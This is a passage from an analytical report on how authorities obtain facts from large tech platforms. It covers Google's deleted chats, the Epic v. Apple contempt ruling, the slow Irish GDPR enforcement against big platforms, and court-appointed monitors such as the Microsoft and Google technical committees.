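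Three federal judges later considered the same practice:

- In March 2023 James Donato, in the app store case, found that Google had meant to keep the chats out of the litigation. He made it pay the other side's legal costs on the issue and later allowed the jury to infer that the lost chats would have hurt Google. The jury found against the company that December.
- In August 2024 Amit Mehta, in the search case, declined to punish Google because doing so would not have changed his finding that it was an illegal monopolist. He warned that it might not be so lucky next time.
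- In April 2025 Leonie Brinkema, in the advertising case, said the conduct might well be sanctionable but saw no need to decide, since she had already found Google liable on other evidence.

Google lost all three cases despite deleting the chats, but nobody will ever know what the chats contained. Two of the judges did not sanction Google for the deletions because they had enough other evidence. An authority with less evidence would need the missing messages far more, and its case might never reach a judge.

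### Epic v. Apple

A lawsuit by Epic Games, the maker of the video game *Fortnite*, forced the fullest disclosure of how a platform decided what to tell an authority. Epic sued Apple in 2020 after Apple removed *Fortnite* from the App Store for offering its own way to pay. Apple took 30 percent of most in-app purchases of digital goods and barred developers from pointing customers to cheaper payment elsewhere. In September 2021 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected most of Epic's claims, but she found that this ban kept users from making an informed choice. Her injunction stopped Apple from prohibiting "buttons, external links, or other calls to action" that send customers to other ways of paying.

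The injunction took effect in January 2024, after Apple's appeals had failed. Apple allowed links but charged a 27 percent commission on anything a customer bought within seven days of following one. It also limited each app to a single plain link in one place and showed users a warning screen. Apple told the court in a filing that it had complied.

Epic disagreed, and the judge held a hearing in May 2024 to find out whether the plan complied and how Apple had arrived at its figure. Apple's vice-president of finance testified that the company had set the commission on 16 January 2024, the day it announced the plan. Apple also relied on a report by the consultancy Analysis Group as the basis for the rate.

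Apple's own documents contradicted both accounts. The appeal court's opinion, reprinted in Apple's *Appendix to Application Directed to the Honorable Elena Kagan to Stay Mandate* (2026), describes those documents. In May 2023 Apple compared two proposals. One would have charged no commission but restricted the links, and the other would have charged 27 percent with few restrictions. Apple studied what each would cost it, then adopted the commission from one and the restrictions from the other. The record indicated that Apple had picked the rate in July 2023, about six months before the date on the consultants' report.

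Apple had also worked out that hardly any developer would gain from a link. It set the commission on linked sales at 27 percent, taking 3 points off its usual rate for payment processing, which it knew would cost developers more than 3 percent. If processing costs 3.5 percent, a developer keeps $70 from a $100 sale inside the app and $69.50 from a linked sale. Some customers also give up on the way to the website, which Apple's staff called "breakage", but the developer earns less even if none do. With no commission, it would keep $96.50 and come out ahead unless more than about 27 percent of customers dropped out.

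During the hearing, Gonzalez Rogers came to suspect that Apple was giving her a "reverse-engineered, litigation-ready justification". She ordered it to produce every document about how it had made the decision. Apple claimed that many were confidential legal advice, but then withdrew or lost most of those claims. According to Perkins Coie's *Epic v. Apple*, the judge found that Apple had withheld ordinary business documents and that its errors all favoured Apple. A second hearing followed in February 2025.

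On 30 April 2025 she held Apple in civil contempt for wilfully violating the injunction and barred it from charging any commission on linked purchases. She found that the finance executive had lied under oath, and referred him and the company to prosecutors for possible criminal contempt. Apple also had to pay for the outside review of its confidentiality claims and for Epic's legal fees in that dispute (A&O Shearman, *Northern District Of California Finds Willful Violation Of Injunction By Apple*, 2025). By then Apple had applied the 27 percent rate for the fifteen months since it declared that it was complying.

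On appeal, Apple argued that its notice had been transparent and that it owed the court no further detail because Epic had not asked for documents before the first hearing. The three appeal judges said Apple was ignoring the finding that it had tried to mislead the court with pretexts. They upheld the contempt ruling on 11 December 2025.

The appeals court, however, reversed the ban on commissions because it was too punitive for a civil case. It held that Apple deserves "some compensation" for intellectual property it uses directly to make linked purchases possible (Nylen and Sisco, *Apple Loses Appeals Court Ruling in App Store Fight With Epic*, 2025). According to Perkins Coie, that compensation is limited to the cost genuinely and reasonably necessary for coordinating the links, with nothing for security or privacy features. Apple may not charge a commission until Gonzalez Rogers approves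 a rate, and MacRumors' *Apple Asks Supreme Court to Review App Store Contempt Ruling* (2026) reported in May that it had collected nothing on such purchases since April 2025.

The judge could easily supervise a commission of zero because she didn't need to know Apple's costs. A commission based on cost puts her in the position of the regulator in Laffont and Tirole's model, who sets a payment for a firm that knows its costs better than the regulator does. Apple has a strong incentive to present those costs as high. It told the Supreme Court that regulators around the world were watching to see what rate it might charge, according to Mint's *Epic Games lawsuit* (2026).

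Engadget's *The Supreme Court will hear an appeal in the long-running case* (2026) reports that the Court agreed in June 2026 to hear Apple's challenge to the contempt finding, but not its objection that the injunction covers developers other than Epic. The justices will hear argument on 11 January 2027 on whether a court can hold a company in contempt for breaking the "spirit" of an order whose text does not ban what the company did. Apple points out that the injunction never mentioned commissions. According to PocketGamer.biz's *Epic Games tells Supreme Court that Apple was rightly held in contempt*, Apple also says that for over 140 years courts have held parties in civil contempt only where there was no "fair ground of doubt" that they had disobeyed.

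The Justice Department thinks the lower courts penalised Apple improperly and has asked to take part in the argument (Koenig, 2026, *DOJ Wants Time In Apple's High Court Contempt Args*). But The News International's *Apple vs Epic* notes that the department accepts the contempt finding for some of the restrictions on links, including the rule that they be plain. The appeal judges had also held that two of Apple's restrictions broke the letter of the injunction as well as its spirit.

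Apple has a fair point that a company should be able to tell from an order what it must not do. But if courts can enforce only an order's literal wording, whoever drafts it has to foresee every way around it, and the company is far better placed to work those out. Apple was studying its options for a new commission more than a year after the judge wrote the injunction, while it was still appealing against it.

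### What each route could reach

| Case | What brought out the facts | Time from the company's account to its correction |
|---|---|---|
| Street View | A regulator's request for the raw data | 17 days |
| Airbnb | Outsiders' own copies of the listings | 10 weeks |
| Apple | Documents the judge compelled after testimony | 11 months |
| Uber in Portland | Employees who spoke to a newspaper | 27 months |
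| TikTok | The company's own discovery | Up to 43 months |
| Google's chats | The other side's questions and a judge's inquiry | 29 months; the chats themselves are lost |

Six cases are too few to prove which route is faster, and the regulators were asking for very different things. The limits of each route are clearer. Raw data can correct a company that is mistaken, as Google's spokesmen may have been, because the data does not depend on what employees believe or remember. But it does not show why the company acted. The Hamburg regulator could learn from the data that the cars had recorded content, but the FCC needed internal documents to discover who had known.

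Internal documents are the best evidence of motive, and they were decisive against Apple. They help only if the company has kept them and the authority knows which ones to ask for, and the company can contest each request. Epic, a rival with a lot of money at stake, pursued the case for years. Few regulators could devote as many lawyers to a single decision about a fee.

Sworn testimony was the weakest way to get the facts on its own. In May 2024 an Apple witness gave the judge a false date. The testimony became useful later because it had committed Apple to a definite story that she could compare with the documents, and because lying under oath is a crime. The threat of prosecution can also silence a witness, as it did the Street View engineer.

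Leaks revealed information that no official had thought to ask for. But they depend on someone being willing to risk a career, and MacGann's files became public years after the events in them. Outside researchers can measure a platform without anyone's permission, which is why Cox and Slee could check Airbnb's figures when the city could not. But they could count only what the website displayed, and had no access to the booking records that the attorney general had subpoenaed. If Airbnb's service had no public pages, they would have had nothing to copy.

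### How often do companies mislead regulators?

These cases are not enough to answer that question, because they include only the misleading answers that came to light. There are seven, including WhatsApp. If authorities detect half of all misleading answers, the total would be 14. If they detect one in fifty, it would be 350. The record gives no reason to think either rate more likely. Nobody has counted the accurate answers that companies gave over the same years, which probably run to many thousands, because officials have nothing to announce when an answer turns out to be true.

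The known cases are also unlikely to be typical. Most came to light through a determined opponent, a disaffected employee or a public website that outsiders could copy. A false statement about a system that only a few loyal engineers understand would not be exposed in any of these ways. The seven cases may not all involve lies, either. Gonzalez Rogers found that Apple's executive had lied, but TikTok may have been mistaken about its own servers.

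An authority could estimate how often platforms give false answers by checking a random sample of their answers. If it checked 60 and found every one accurate, it could be about 95 percent confident that fewer than one answer in 20 was false. This holds only if its checks would expose any false answer in the sample, so for a question like the one about TikTok's servers, it would need someone who could inspect the servers.

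## Why was privacy enforcement against the largest platforms slow?

Even when a regulator has the facts, it must still reach a decision that survives in court, and in European privacy law this has often taken years. In December 2018 Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) began investigating whether WhatsApp told people clearly enough what it did with their data. Much of the evidence was in WhatsApp's published privacy notice. As of April 2026, WhatsApp had still not paid the resulting €225 million fine.

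### The path of a cross-border case

The GDPR, the EU privacy law that has applied since May 2018, lets national regulators fine a company up to 4 percent of its worldwide turnover. When a company handles the data of people in several countries, the regulators have to decide the case together:

1. Someone complains to the regulator in their own country, or a regulator opens an inquiry on its own initiative.
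2. The regulators pass the case to the lead authority, which is the regulator of the country where the company has its main EU establishment.
3. The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other regulators concerned.
4. The others have four weeks to raise a "relevant and reasoned objection". The lead authority can revise its draft to satisfy them, as the DPC did recently in a case about a deleted Microsoft account.
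5. If they still disagree, the European Data Protection Board, on which all the national regulators sit, settles the disputed points by vote. It normally has one or two months and needs a two-thirds majority, but a simple majority is enough after that.
6. The lead authority has a month to issue a final decision that follows the Board's ruling. The company can then appeal.

The GDPR set no time limit for the investigation, only for the steps after the lead authority sent out its draft decision. Until then, the other regulators could do little except take emergency measures in their own countries for up to three months, so a slow lead authority held up enforcement across the EU.

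The DPC took two years to produce a draft in the WhatsApp case, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-97/23 P* (2026). The objections, the Board's vote and the final decision took another eight months.

### Why so many cases went to Ireland

Many of the largest American platforms have their European headquarters in Ireland, where corporate taxes are low. This made Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) the lead authority for Google, Meta, Apple and Microsoft, and later for TikTok. Luxembourg's regulator took the lead on Amazon, the Netherlands' on Netflix and Uber, and Sweden's on Spotify. *Europe's enforcement paralysis* (Ryan and Toner 2021), a report from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights group, found that Ireland, with about 1 percent of the EU's population, had received a fifth of all the complaints that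 regulators referred to one another in the GDPR's first three years.

*5 years* (Ryan, 2023) shows from the DPC's own statistics that 87 percent of the cross-border complaints the DPC received concerned eight companies, including Meta, Google, Airbnb and Tinder.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) had a budget of about €19 million in 2021, the fifth largest among EU privacy regulators. Ryan and Toner treated this ranking as evidence that money no longer explained the delay, and noted that Spain's regulator had sent out ten times as many draft decisions on a smaller budget. But the ranking is a poor measure of whether the DPC had enough money, because most of its cross-border work concerned some of the world's richest companies. Germany's regulators together had almost €95 million and led few of those cases.

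Staff turnover was also a problem. The Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives a workforce of 196 at the start of 2023. In 2022, 45 people left and 45 joined, so the DPC replaced nearly a quarter of its staff while it was preparing its two largest cases against Meta. It has since grown to 295 people, and only 22 left in 2025.

Few regulators had many people who understood the technology. In 2021, Ryan and Toner asked regulators across the EU for figures and counted 293 technical specialists among 3,014 staff, or 9.7 percent. More than half of the member states had four or fewer specialists. The count included people who worked on technology policy, research and certification, so presumably fewer could have examined a platform's code. The DPC was still advertising for "regulatory technologists" in 2025.

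### Measures of the delay

Ryan and Toner's most quoted figure is that 98 percent of the major cases referred to Ireland were unresolved in May 2021. Using data from the Board and from freedom-of-information requests, they took the 164 cross-border cases that the DPC led and subtracted the four on which it had sent out a draft decision. This method counts a case as unresolved whether it was three weeks or three years old, and whether it concerned one person's deleted account or Facebook's whole advertising business, but four draft decisions in three years is still very few.

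The Austrian campaign group noyb, which brings many of the complaints against large platforms, uses a different measure. Its *Only 1.3% of cases before EU DPAs result in a fine* (2025) divides the number of fines by the number of cases before each regulator between 2018 and 2023, using the Board's statistics. Ireland's share was 0.26 percent and Slovakia's, the highest, was 6.84 percent. This is a weak test of how regulators treat platforms, because most complaints are small and some are unfounded. France's share was only 0.10 percent, yet it ranks second in Europe for the total value of its fines.

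The DPC had 87 inquiries open at the end of 2025, 53 of them cross-border, according to Arthur Cox's *The Data Protection Commission’s 2025 Annual Report*. It submitted seven final cross-border decisions to the other regulators that year. At that rate it would need more than seven years to finish the 53, even if it opened no new ones. It handled cross-border complaints from individuals faster, concluding 208 in 2025, up 43 percent on the year before, but it received 315.

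Most of these complaints never produce a finding against anyone. By 2022 the DPC was closing 83 percent of its cross-border complaints by "amicable resolution", in which the company satisfies the person who complained. This is a sensible way to recover a locked account, but Ryan argues that the DPC also used it where the Board's guidelines advise against it, for companies that reoffend and for practices that affect many people. A company can satisfy each person who complains about a practice and still continue it for everyone else.

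### What the other regulators changed

Critics accuse the DPC of being lenient as well as slow. The Board's interventions are the best evidence on whether it was lenient, because the other regulators reviewed the same drafts and reached different conclusions.

| Case | Irish draft | Final decision |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp's information to users (2021) | Fine of €30 million to €50 million | Fine of €225 million |
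| Facebook's legal basis for personalised advertising (2022) | Fine of €28 million to €36 million | Fine of €210 million |
| Meta's transfers of Facebook data to the United States (2023) | Order to suspend transfers, no fine | The order and a fine of €1.2 billion |

In the WhatsApp case, eight regulators objected, partly because they thought the fine was too low for such a serious matter (as reported in BIIA's *Ireland fines WhatsApp 225 million euros after EDPB intervenes*). The DPC said the Board then gave it a "clear instruction" to increase the fine.

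In the advertising case, the regulators disagreed about the law. When the GDPR took effect, Facebook stopped relying on users' consent to personalised advertising and argued that such advertising was part of its contract with them. The DPC's draft decision accepted that this could be lawful and proposed a fine only because Facebook had explained it badly to users. The Board rejected the contract argument, and the fine rose about sixfold. A parallel decision on Instagram brought the total for the two services to €390 million.

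The three final fines in the table add up to €1.635 billion, while the DPC's drafts proposed at most €86 million. The DPC therefore imposed over €1.5 billion, nearly two fifths of all its fines since 2018, only because other regulators objected.

ICCL's *EU Big Tech enforcement reaches crisis point ahead of 5-year anniversary* (2023) now reports that the Board overruled 67 percent of Irish decisions in large investigations, consistent with six out of nine. Ryan's first figure was 75 percent, or six out of eight, but two weeks later the Board added a missing decision to its public register. One decision moved the figure by eight points, so the exact percentage matters little. But the Board had overruled only one other country's regulator, and only once. Ireland's cases were larger and more contentious than most, so they were likely to draw more objections, but that does not explain why nearly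 all the objections asked for tougher action.

Regulators have disagreed less over more recent decisions. The DPC and the other regulators agreed on its €530 million fine for TikTok in 2025 without a vote of the Board. By then the DPC had several Board rulings to follow, and two new commissioners had replaced its long-serving head.

The DPC also challenged the Board in court. In the advertising cases, the Board had told it to open new investigations into how Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp used especially sensitive data, such as data on health and political opinions. The DPC argued that the Board had no power to order this. In January 2025, the EU's General Court ruled that the Board can require a lead authority to widen an investigation. The dispute took about two years to resolve, and noyb had made the underlying complaints in 2018.

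### Why the fines remain unpaid

By April 2026 the DPC had imposed €4.04 billion in fines and collected about €20 million, or half a percent. Its published list includes twelve fines of more than €1 million, all on technology companies. Eleven are under appeal, and Meta has paid the other, which was €17 million. Nearly all the others on the list that have paid are Irish bodies such as councils, banks and health services.

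Much of the delay comes from Irish law. The DPC cannot collect a fine until a court confirms it and any appeal has ended, so a company has reason to appeal even if it expects to lose. At an interest rate of 3 percent, a company that keeps €1.2 billion earns €36 million a year, more than the DPC's 2025 budget of €29.12 million, though a court might add interest or costs at the end. The DPC gains nothing from collecting sooner, since the money goes to the Irish treasury.

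The appeals have raised questions that nobody had answered when the GDPR took effect:

- LinkedIn is contesting a €310 million fine. In December 2025 the Irish High Court spent three days on preliminary questions about what kind of appeal the law allows, including whether a company can bring evidence that it never showed the DPC. If it can, a company could withhold its best evidence during an investigation and produce it in court.
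- WhatsApp wanted to challenge the Board's decision directly in the EU courts, as well as challenging the DPC's in Ireland. The General Court refused to hear it in 2022. In February 2026 the Court of Justice ruled that it must, because the Board's decision had bound the DPC and left it no discretion. The EU courts had taken more than four years to establish that WhatsApp could bring the case, and the General Court now has to decide it.
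- Meta asked the Irish courts to pause one of its own appeals until the WhatsApp case was over. The High Court agreed, but the Court of Appeal reversed this in May 2025 at the DPC's request.

WhatsApp welcomed the February ruling and called the Board an "unelected authority" whose decisions can affect people and businesses across the EU, according to The Irish Times' *WhatsApp wins right to challenge €225m Irish privacy fine* (2026). The complaint has some merit because the Board had multiplied WhatsApp's fine several times over, and until the ruling WhatsApp could not challenge the Board itself. But the ruling also gives every company in a disputed case a second set of courts in which to bring a challenge.

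An appeal can suspend orders as well as fines, and the suspension of orders matters more to users. In April 2025 the DPC ordered TikTok to make its data transfers to China lawful within six months or stop them. TikTok told the High Court that complying would mean moving thousands of staff and spending billions of dollars, and in November the court suspended the order on condition that TikTok told its users more about the transfers. The Supreme Court left the suspension in place in April 2026. When the High Court ruled on the case itself that June, it rejected most of TikTok's arguments and upheld the DPC's findings (Arthur Cox, *The TikTok decision*). By then the transfers had continued for more than a year after the DPC found them unlawful.

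### Too close to the companies, or too cautious?

Critics think the DPC was too close to the companies it regulated. They point to preparatory meetings, at which companies discussed their plans with officials before any complaint or inquiry. Such contact is routine, and in 2025 the DPC recorded 498 "supervision engagements" with the multinational technology sector. Of the 352 that concerned technology companies directly, the DPC started 200 and the companies 152. It finished four large inquiries that year, not all of them about technology companies. In July 2021 the Irish parliament's justice committee had told the DPC to shift its emphasis urgently from guidance to enforcement.

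The DPC says that early contact lets it prevent infringements. For example, it persuaded the online marketplace Etsy to tell users of its chatbot how long it would keep their data. These meetings also give officials facts they could not easily get otherwise. The danger is the kind of soft capture that Agrell and Gautier modelled, in which officials settle for the facts a firm offers. An official who has advised on a product may also find it awkward to condemn it later. But the numbers don't show what happened in the meetings, or whether the DPC went easy on a company because of them.

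The second piece of evidence is the Irish government's appointment of Niamh Sweeney in September 2025 as the third data protection commissioner, for a five-year term from 13 October (Law Society of Ireland's *Extra commissioner for Data Protection appointed* (2025)). She had worked at Meta from 2015 to 2021, first as head of public policy for Facebook in Ireland and then for WhatsApp in Europe. The ICCL complained to the European Commission that the selection process did not protect the regulator's independence, arguing that EU law requires such authorities to be "above any suspicion of partiality" (The Record's *Former Meta lobbyist’s appointment to Irish data commission ‘conflict of interest’*).

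The complaint was partly about the selection panel. It included a lawyer who had worked for large technology companies, and another candidate had already objected to this, according to the Irish Examiner's *'Outrage' as former tech giant lobbyist appointed to Data Protection Commission*. The ICCL also criticised the panel for having no technical experts. Ireland's justice department said it was "fully satisfied" with the appointment. A European Commission spokesman told the Irish broadcaster RTÉ that the Commission was not involved in such appointments and had no power to act on them.

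In Sweeney's defence, a former colleague argued in the *Irish Examiner* that her inside knowledge could make her a powerful asset to the regulator. A regulator that knows much less than the companies it oversees needs people who understand how they work. However, Sweeney worked in public policy at Meta, which would have taught her more about how the company deals with governments than about its systems. The DPC is also still defending fines in court for things Meta did while she worked there.

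Sweeney took up the post in October 2025, so the appointment cannot explain earlier delays. The draft decisions that the Board overruled were all several years old by then. The appointment is evidence about the DPC's future independence, and any effect will appear in decisions the DPC has yet to make.

The DPC attributes its slowness to a heavy caseload and careful opponents. It received 16,160 new cases in 2025, 45 percent more than the year before, and noted that many people now use AI to write longer and more complicated complaints. It says companies have brought several sets of legal proceedings at once, in Irish and European courts. A regulator that expects to defend every step in court has good reason to be slow and thorough, and the TikTok judgment suggests that thoroughness can help. The DPC also resolved more complaints as it hired more people, which supports its claim that it needed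 them. However, noyb points out that the Dutch regulator's budget grew by 62 percent in four years without a significant increase in fines.

The DPC's defenders also cite the total value of its fines. It has imposed eight of the ten largest GDPR fines and almost four times as much in fines as France, according to RTÉ's *Ireland remains Europe's top data enforcer with €4bn total fines*. A high total would be expected because the DPC is the lead authority for most of the largest companies, and other regulators insisted on much of it. In its 2021 annual report, the DPC itself criticised people who judge a regulator by the size of its fines, according to Inside Privacy's *Irish Data Protection Commission Publishes 2021 Annual Report* (2022).

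Workload and litigation explain much of the delay, but they explain less well why the DPC's drafts were so mild, since proposing a €200 million fine takes little more work than proposing a €40 million one. Caution might explain some of the mildness, because a smaller fine is easier to defend on appeal. But WhatsApp appealed against the larger fine and would probably have appealed against the smaller one too.

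The companies' advantage in information also explains only part of the delay. It mattered in the TikTok inquiry, where the company gave incorrect information about its servers. But the dispute over Facebook's advertising was mainly about whether a contract can replace consent, and most of the relevant facts were public from the day Facebook changed its terms. The DPC still took more than four years to reach a final decision, and better access to Facebook's systems would not have saved much of that time.

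### Deadlines from 2027

The EU has responded with a law on procedure, Regulation 2025/2518, adopted in November 2025. It came into force on 1 January 2026 but covers only cross-border cases that begin after 2 April 2027, according to Matheson's *New era for cross-border GDPR enforcement*. The DPC's existing backlog will therefore stay under the old rules.

The regulation gives investigations a deadline for the first time. A lead authority will generally have 15 months to produce a draft decision, and up to 12 more in complex cases. Every regulator will also have to apply the same admissibility test to complaints, which should stop cases from stalling because one country accepts a form of complaint that another rejects. A regulator must then pass cross-border complaints promptly to the lead authority.

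It also creates a quicker way to close cases. According to Mondaq's *Looking Forward to GDPR Enforcement* (2026), the authority can end a complaint early if the company has already stopped the alleged violation, unless the complainant objects. This should free staff for larger investigations, but it could also extend the pattern that Ryan criticised, in which a company satisfies the people who complain and never receives a ruling on what it did to everyone else.

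The deadline would not have shortened the WhatsApp case that opened this section. The DPC took 24 months to draft its decision, and the new rules would allow 27 months for a case of that complexity. The regulation also does not shorten appeals, and WhatsApp's appeal has already lasted more than twice as long as the drafting.

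## Did independent monitors and auditors close the gap?

A regulator with too few staff to examine a company itself can order the company to admit outside inspectors. American and European authorities have required this of platforms for more than twenty years, usually at the company's expense. One inspector approved Facebook's privacy controls two years after the Cambridge Analytica leak. Others spent most of a decade at Microsoft reading its source code.

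### Facebook's assessor

In 2012 the FTC settled charges that Facebook had broken its privacy promises to users. It ordered the company to run a comprehensive privacy programme and to have an independent professional assess it every two years for 20 years. Facebook chose and paid the assessor, the accounting firm PwC, subject to the FTC's approval.

An assessment of this kind is narrower than what most people mean by an audit. The company's managers list its controls and assert that they work, and the assessor tests those assertions. If one control requires every app developer to accept Facebook's data policy, the assessor can check a sample of developers, find that all of them accepted it, and report that the control works, without learning whether any of them sold the data.

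In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at Cambridge University, used a personality quiz app to collect data on up to 87 million Facebook users, only about 270,000 of whom had installed it. He passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Facebook learned of this from a newspaper in December 2015 and asked for the data to be deleted. PwC's report on the two years to February 2017 still found Facebook's privacy controls effective. The scale of the leak became public only in March 2018.

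PwC had noticed a related problem in 2013, when it found only "limited evidence" that Facebook had checked whether phone makers followed its data rules. PwC still judged the programme effective. Facebook told a US senator about the finding five years later.

A stricter assessor might not have caught Kogan in the act. Facebook then allowed apps to collect data about users' friends, and he handed the data over outside Facebook's systems, so inspecting its code could not have revealed the transfer. But some employees knew by the end of 2015, and an assessor who asked them in 2016 for every known case of misuse should have heard about this one. The FTC later alleged that Facebook did not screen developers before giving them data, and that a developer's financial value to the company influenced how it enforced its rules. Interviews and internal records could have exposed both problems, which a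 list of controls written by managers was unlikely to reveal.

In a 2019 settlement, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, and the FTC changed the duties of the company's outside privacy assessor. The assessor must now gather facts, sample and test independently, and may not rely primarily on what managers assert. The FTC can remove the assessor, and Facebook may not mislead it, but Facebook still pays for its work.

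The FTC announced in May 2023 that the new assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme. Meta called the FTC's wider action against it a political stunt. Comparing the assessments before and after the 2019 settlement is the closest the record comes to an experiment, because the company and the source of the assessor's fee stayed the same while the rules about evidence and dismissal changed. The comparison is imperfect, however, because the settlement also set more requirements that the privacy programme could fail to meet, and after a $5 billion penalty any new assessor would have been wary of missing problems as its predecessor had.

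### Remedies that the company designed

The European Commission has fined Google billions of euros but largely left it to decide how to comply. One reason may be a 2007 court ruling. The Commission had ordered Microsoft to accept and pay for a monitor with access to its staff, premises and source code. The court held that the Commission could not give such powers to an outsider or make the company pay.

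In June 2017 the Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own price-comparison service in search results. Google responded by letting competing services bid against its own for places in the box of product pictures. A competitor that wins a place pays Google, while a payment from Google's own service stays inside the group, so the parent company gains whoever wins. *Designing the Technical Committee for the United States v. Google* (Arnao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that traffic to the competing services kept falling. Some of its co-authors are not neutral, because they work for DuckDuckGo and adMarketplace, which compete with Google. However, the Commission also told Google in March 2025 that its preliminary view was that Google still favoured its own services.

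Google's response to the 2018 Android decision had a subtler flaw. It offered European buyers of new phones a choice of search engine, but made competitors bid for a place on the screen and set the price per installation instead of per appearance. Suppose 5 percent of the people who see engine A choose it, and it earns €2 from each of them, while 1 percent choose engine B, which earns €6 from each. Every appearance is worth 10 cents to A and 6 cents to B. But A can afford at most €2 per installation and B can afford €6, so B gets the place even though five times as many people would choose A. Arnao and colleagues say that this filled the screen with poor-quality engines. Google dropped the auction in 2021, by their account to avoid a noncompliance proceeding.

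Microsoft's browser choice screen shows how long even an obvious failure can last when nobody checks. In 2009 the company promised the European Commission that it would show European Windows users a screen listing competing browsers. From May 2011 the screen failed to appear for some 15 million users for 14 months, which Microsoft blamed on a technical error. The Commission had been relying on Microsoft's own compliance reports. It fined the company €561 million in 2013.

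An independent monitor is of limited use if the company withholds information from it. In 2020 the French competition authority intervened in a dispute over what Google should pay newspapers for using their content. It fined Google €500 million in 2021 for disobeying its interim orders, and in 2022 it accepted commitments from Google, to be checked by an independent monitor. In March 2024 it fined Google another €250 million for breaking several of these commitments, partly by failing to cooperate with the monitor. Google did not contest the facts. The monitor still helped, because refusing to answer it was a breach that the authority could punish without proving what the answer would have been.

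### The Microsoft committee

American courts had already tried something more intrusive. In 2002 a federal court approved a settlement of the government's monopoly case against Microsoft and set up a technical committee of three software design experts, paid for by Microsoft. The government chose one member, Microsoft chose another, and those two chose the third.

According to Arnao and colleagues, the committee had grown to 40 people by 2006, with offices in Palo Alto, California, and near Microsoft's in Washington state. Its staff read source code, interviewed employees and installed monitoring software in data centres. They also built tools to test Windows Vista and Internet Explorer 7 before release, when changes were still easy to make. Some proposals for evaluators based inside AI companies resemble this arrangement.

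Its hardest task came from Microsoft's duty to document the protocols, the rules by which Windows computers communicate with Microsoft's servers, so that competitors could build servers that worked equally well. This duty was easy to state but very hard to check. The judge knew far less than Microsoft about its software and could only set the duty in general terms, so nobody could tell from the judgment when the documentation was good enough.

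The committee and Microsoft worked out a test for the documentation. In a project that began in 2005, engineers compared it with real traffic between Windows computers and servers, using parsers, programs that read a message according to written rules. If the documentation described a field as four bytes long and the real message used eight, the parser failed, revealing an error in the documentation. Staff logged each fault as an "issue" and ranked it. Microsoft had seven days to deal with high-priority issues and 17 days for medium ones. The number and age of open issues became the measure of whether the documentation was good enough, and a judge with no engineering training could follow both from one hearing to the next.

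Microsoft's documentation team grew from 10 people to 800 by late 2008. The company had first expected the work to take nine months, and it later admitted to the judge that it had drastically underestimated the "complexity, cost, and duration". Engineers who understood the protocols had left and the remaining records were inadequate, so Microsoft wasn't simply hiding the answers. The committee sometimes wrote documentation itself, which Microsoft adopted unchanged. Unlike in the usual information gap, nobody had the facts in usable form until an outsider demanded them. Parallel European enforcement also pushed Microsoft to hire, so the committee was not solely responsible for the team's growth.

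It is much less clear whether competition recovered. Internet Explorer's share of browser use fell from over 90 percent when the judgment began to less than half worldwide when the judgment expired in 2011. The judgment had stopped Microsoft from punishing computer makers that installed other browsers, which probably helped Firefox and Chrome, but both were widely considered better products. Windows still ran about nine in ten personal computers in 2011. Its strongest challenge came from smartphones and web applications, for which the protocol documents mattered little. Arnao and colleagues call the committee's work a success, but their evidence covers access, staffing and documentation and does not show that customers had more choice as a result.

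### The Google search committee

Judge Amit Mehta used the Microsoft committee as a model after he found that Google held illegal monopolies in search and search advertising. His *Final Judgment* (2025), dated 5 December, requires Google to share some of its search data with approved competitors and to supply them with search results and advertisements. A five-person technical committee oversees this. The Justice Department, a group of states led by Colorado and Google each chose one member, and a majority of those three chose the other two, so the government side could outvote Google's nominee.

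According to Courthouse News' *Judge approves final members to committee crafting remedies to Google search monopoly*, the committee's chair is Tammy Savage, a former Microsoft executive chosen by the Justice Department. The states chose Gerry Campbell, formerly of AOL, and Google chose the Cornell economist John Abowd. They added Dirk Bergemann, a Yale economist who studies markets for data, and CJ Saretto, chief technology officer of the legal services company Axiom, who had spent 14 years at Microsoft.

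The committee's members may interview Google's employees, copy documents, enter its premises, and study its source code and algorithms. They must report to the government every three months at first, and immediately if they suspect that Google is breaking the judgment or trying to circumvent its "intended purposes". That wording gives them a reason to report a workaround like the one Apple devised for its App Store, even if no specific term forbids it.

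Google pays its overseers, as Microsoft did, so the parties argued over how much. The government wanted members to work full time for salaries comparable to those of senior Silicon Valley executives. Google wanted part-time work at rates closer to an expert witness's, and one-year terms (PYMNTS's *Federal Judge Seeks Clarity on Roles and Pay for Oversight Panel*, 2026). Google argued, plausibly, that most of the work would come in the first year, but Mehta pointed out that yearly renewal would also mean a yearly negotiation between the overseers and the company they oversee. He sided with the government on both pay and term (Law360's *DOJ Allowed To Dictate Pay, Term Of Google Search Watchers*). Google can still dispute a bill, but it must put the money in escrow and prove that the expense is unreasonable.

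The committee was slow to start. Mehta appointed the first three members on 21 January 2026, and they could not begin until 30 March because the parties were negotiating their contracts. The Justice Department's *Plaintiffs’ First Status Report on Google’s Compliance with the Final Judgment* (2026) lists other delays:

- On 2 April the government passed on the members' request to interview someone at Google who knew about security standards. By 4 May Google had not given them a name.
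- Google sent its first draft of the agreement on access to source code on 14 April, more than four months after the judgment. The parties had not signed it by 4 May.
- The government rejected Google's first choice of internal compliance officer and approved a second in late March.

Google's opponents wrote that account, but it is not all unfavourable to the company. Google delivered the first batch of documents about its existing syndication contracts four days after the members demanded them, and paid the members' first invoices within three weeks.

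The next dispute was about what Google could learn from the committee. Competitors who want Google's data have to explain their plans, and Google asked to see every outside submission the committee had "considered" in making a recommendation. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Order* (2026) of 29 May limited this to material the committee had "relied upon" for the important parts of a recommendation. Mehta thought that competitors would otherwise hold back, and that the remedy depended on their talking freely. He rejected the Colorado group's proposal to keep competitors' business plans from Google and its lawyers unless a judge ordered otherwise. Google may ask for a plan if it believes in good faith that it needs one to decide whether to object.

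Google's argument was serious because the committee's advice may decide who receives Google's data, and Google cannot easily rebut evidence it has not seen. Mehta answered that Google had already lost at trial and would still see the basis of each recommendation, could ask for more and could object in court. He has not always ruled against Google. According to May (2026), in *US judge in Google search antitrust case wary of technical committee*, he said in June that Google deserved more information about the committee itself.

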